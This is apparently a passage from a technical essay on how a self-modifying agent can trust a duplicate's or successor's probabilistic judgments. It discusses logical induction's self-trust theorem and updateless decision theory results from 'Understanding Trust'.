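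The 2013 draft was not written to address duplicates, but the principle also applies to them. Suppose a device uses the same P as the agent, and the agent gives some positive probability to the claim that P(B) is at least 95 per cent. Then P(B) is at least 95 per cent, since otherwise the agent would be certain that it was lower. So the agent can think the device might display a high probability for B only if the agent already gives B a probability at least that high.

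But for that reason the agent learns nothing from the display. P already includes every logical consequence of the axioms, so it assigns 100 per cent to the lemma A before anyone looks for a proof. No physical machine could be such a duplicate. The forum post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* points out that the fixed-point argument shows that P exists but not how to compute it. An agent can also know its own probabilities without having reason to think them accurate.

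### Conclusions that further facts can overturn

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could extend their 2013 construction to probabilistic environments only crudely, and left open what rule a self-modifying agent should use to act on probabilities. One difficulty is that a proof stays valid when premises are added, whereas new information can make a probable conclusion improbable. If the duplicate has proved Safe(X) from true premises, nothing else the agent knows can undermine the proof. If the duplicate only considers X 99 per cent likely to be safe, the guarantee is much weaker, because the agent may know something that makes X less likely to be safe.

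Suppose the duplicate has tested the rewritten program and puts the chance that it is safe at 99 per cent. The agent has also seen a warning in a log file that appears for half of all unsafe programs but only one in a thousand safe ones. Given both the test and the warning, the agent should put the chance at about 17 per cent. It would therefore be wrong to adopt its duplicate's figure, even though neither machine has made a mistake.

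A parent that approves a successor has the same problem. It may know that the successor will act only on conclusions that are at least 99 per cent probable on the successor's evidence, but it needs to know how probable they are when the parent's evidence is included. If the successor starts from the same initial probabilities and has all the parent's evidence, the parent can adopt the successor's figure, because it already reflects everything the parent knows. A later self with a good memory meets these conditions, but a duplicate in another room usually doesn't, because it began with the same memory and has since seen different things. The display would have to show the duplicate's probability along with its new evidence, or how strongly that evidence favours A.

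Another drawback of ordinary probability theory is that it requires B to be at least as probable as C whenever B follows from C. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. A reasoner that knows every consequence of its beliefs is called logically omniscient. The agent in front of the display is uncertain about A only because it hasn't finished thinking, and the ordinary theory leaves out this kind of uncertainty.

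### Self-trust in logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving those probabilities over time. They treat each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents on day n means a probability of 50 per cent on that day. A slow process keeps proving theorems in the background. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited loss.

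Several forms of trust follow from this condition. For example, the inductor comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the statement that T has no contradiction of length f(n), for any computable function f. It learns to believe each such statement in advance, without writing out the long proof that an agent acting only on proofs would need.

An inductor's trust in its own later prices is harder to define. Its current price for a statement is roughly the price it expects to set later, but that match doesn't establish trust. A reasoner could assign a statement 50 per cent and believe that its future self will assign 100 per cent if the statement is false and zero if it is true. Its expected future probability would also be 50 per cent, yet it would expect its future self to be wrong in every case.

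The self-trust theorem excludes this. It applies to a sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, one for each day, and a sequence of probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, …. An efficient program must be able to write down both. It also uses a function f that picks a later day f(n) for each day n. Let J stand for a softened version of the claim "on day f(n), the price of φₙ is above pₙ". J is 0 if the price is at or below pₙ, 1 if the price is above it by more than a small margin, and rises steadily in between. Then, with Eₙ for the expectation on day n:

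Eₙ(J, counted only if φₙ is true) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(J) − an error that tends to 0 as n grows.

Suppose pₙ is 95 per cent, and on day n the inductor assigns a 10 per cent chance to the later price of φₙ being above that. It then assigns at least 9.5 per cent, give or take the error, to the later price being above 95 per cent and φₙ being true. So its probability for φₙ, given that it will later be more than 95 per cent sure of φₙ, is at least about 95 per cent.

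*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares the inductor's trust in its later beliefs with trust in a purely deductive system, and notes that the inductor has only limited-precision access to those beliefs. To see why, let G′ be the sentence "on day f(n) your price for me is below 30 per cent". If the inductor could suppose exactly that the later price will be 30 per cent or more, it would know that G′ is false under that supposition and assign it zero, when trust requires at least 30 per cent. The softened condition avoids this because it gives almost no weight to prices barely above the threshold, and the price of G′ settles very close to 30 per cent.

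### Does self-trust extend to a duplicate?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the theorem for an inductor's own future prices. The application to a duplicate below is not part of their work.

The theorem is about the price that a certain computation produces on day f(n), whichever machine runs it. If a duplicate started earlier or runs faster, it may already have reached day f(n) while the agent is still on day n. Its display then shows the price that the agent would later reach itself. The agent has the same reason to trust this number whether it waits for its own processor to produce it or reads it from the other machine. The theorem therefore applies equally to computations inside and outside the agent, as naturalistic trust requires.

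A duplicate that is also on day n, with the same inputs, assigns the same probability that the agent has already assigned, so trusting it neither helps nor harms the agent. By contrast, for an agent that uses Fallenstein's constant κ, a duplicate's simultaneous verdict is one step weaker than the agent needs.

The agent must know which computation the device performs. It has to establish whether the machine on the desk is running the inductor, has reached day f(n) and reports its prices correctly. These are questions about the physical world, and logical induction deals only with uncertainty about mathematics, so the agent must answer them by other means. If the device has an error rate of 0.1 per cent and a faulty display provides no evidence, this physical uncertainty lowers a probability of 95 per cent to slightly less than 95 per cent.

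If the agent reads the display and adjusts its prices, it has received an input that the duplicate never had, and from then on the two machines carry out different computations. The agent therefore can't assume that the duplicate's prices are still its own future prices. It can still use the theorem if it keeps an unaltered run of the inductor and treats the display as a report about that run.

The guarantee is also asymptotic. The error tends to zero as n grows, but the theorem gives no bound on its size on any given day, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence bounds are poor. The error matters most when the display is surprising. If the agent had given a high price only a 1 per cent chance, an error of 1 percentage point would make the inequality uninformative. The theorem therefore gives the least assurance about lemmas the agent did not expect, which are the most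 useful ones for a duplicate to display.

The agent therefore comes to believe A with roughly the confidence that the device shows, without asserting A as a theorem. It still needs a rule for turning probabilities into choices, because logical induction isn't a method of making decisions. With a threshold of 98 per cent, it could do X when the display shows 99, and refuse to write 3 and 5. But the guarantee covers only the long run, so the agent could still make a bad decision on a particular day.

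### Trust between updateless agents

*Understanding Trust*, the 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues, addresses the missing part, the choice of actions. In the paper, one agent trusts another at the moment of a decision if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The results concern agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

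Counterfactual mugging is the standard example. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, and under most decision theories it should refuse. But committing to pay before the toss is worth $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays.

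In one version of the theory, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy (a response to every observation it might make) at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it reaches its decisions. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a decision made in another.

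In UDT 1.0 the agent chooses each response separately, which allows trust but also failures of coordination. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again after being told that this is the second round. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it probably chose red in the other round, it chooses red in this one too. The paper's main theorem relies on five assumptions to rule out such failures.

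- A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force further self-modifications.
- It is worth exactly as much as pretending to make the change while already having the altered response.
- The agent expects its later choice, described only as "whatever turns out best", to be worth at least as much as the best choice it could name now.
- The agent is certain that the later choice which looks best by itself is also best in combination with its present choice.
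- The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which action this will lead to.

Under these assumptions, an agent using UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. It may still be indifferent, so the theorem doesn't rule out self-modification. Demski and colleagues regard the third assumption as rather strong and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is.

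### A coexisting duplicate in *Understanding Trust*

The theorems are about an agent's attitude to its own other decisions, but the paper notes that the trusting and trusted parties need not be the same agent at different times, and its mathematics has no explicit order of time. The kind of hardware doesn't matter either, as long as it runs the software faithfully. The paper does not discuss a duplicate that exists alongside the agent, so the next three paragraphs are again an addition to it.

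In a footnote to the button example, Demski and colleagues note that if both rounds look identical to the agent, UDT 1.0 chooses green every time. A policy gives one response to one observation, so the agent can't consider choosing green in one round without also considering it in the other. The same calculation applies to two duplicates in identical rooms, who coordinate perfectly without proving anything about each other. But the problem returns if the doors are labelled "room 1" and "room 2", because the duplicates then have different observations.

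The case with the display resembles the labelled rooms, since the agent sees a display and the duplicate doesn't. The mathematics counts everything in the agent's memory as part of its observation, so the agent observes a lemma in its own store just as it observes one on the duplicate's display. In each case it asks which response is best according to its initial probabilities. If it considers the two sources equally reliable, it treats them alike, which satisfies the naturalistic principle without a special axiom.

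But the theorems don't show that the agent makes good use of the display. An agent that doesn't want to modify its duplicate might still ignore everything the duplicate displays. Also, the agent's probabilities in these theorems are those of a logically omniscient reasoner. It passes the display test because it is already certain of every lemma that follows from its axioms and doesn't need the display.

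### Removing omniscience

Demski and colleagues want to replace omniscience with something like logical induction, and explain why this is difficult. An updateless agent relies on its initial probabilities, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything because it has done little computation. A commitment based on them would be close to arbitrary. The agent's observations would also have to include its full list of beliefs, and at any given time a statement describing that list is too long for the inductor to have priced. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the length problem, but that it leads to a trust theorem is still a conjecture.

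*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 note, claims to go further. Because the note is unsigned, its proofs need independent checking before anyone relies on them. The first step is easy to verify directly. If the agent's estimate of its later best choice is too low by at most ε, the error passes through the 2025 proof unchanged, so the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. The rest of the note argues that, for an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the average of these errors tends to zero over time.

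The note adds conditions to reach this conclusion. The agent's estimates must converge to the true values of its options, and either the environment must have a certain structure or the agent must commit itself to exploring. Exploring means trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. In the register example, an agent that explored would write 3 and 5 again and again, and pay $1,000 each time. That conflicts with the requirement that it refuse unsafe actions, whatever it does about the display. An average that tends to zero also permits occasional large errors.

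All of this assumes that the agent and its successor share one set of prices. The note lists as an open question what happens when the successor runs its own inductor and each agent has to evaluate the other's prices. It cites Demski's September 2025 manuscript, *Communication & Trust*, as a possible approach. A duplicate has its own inductor from the start, and its prices differ from the agent's as soon as the two machines receive different inputs.
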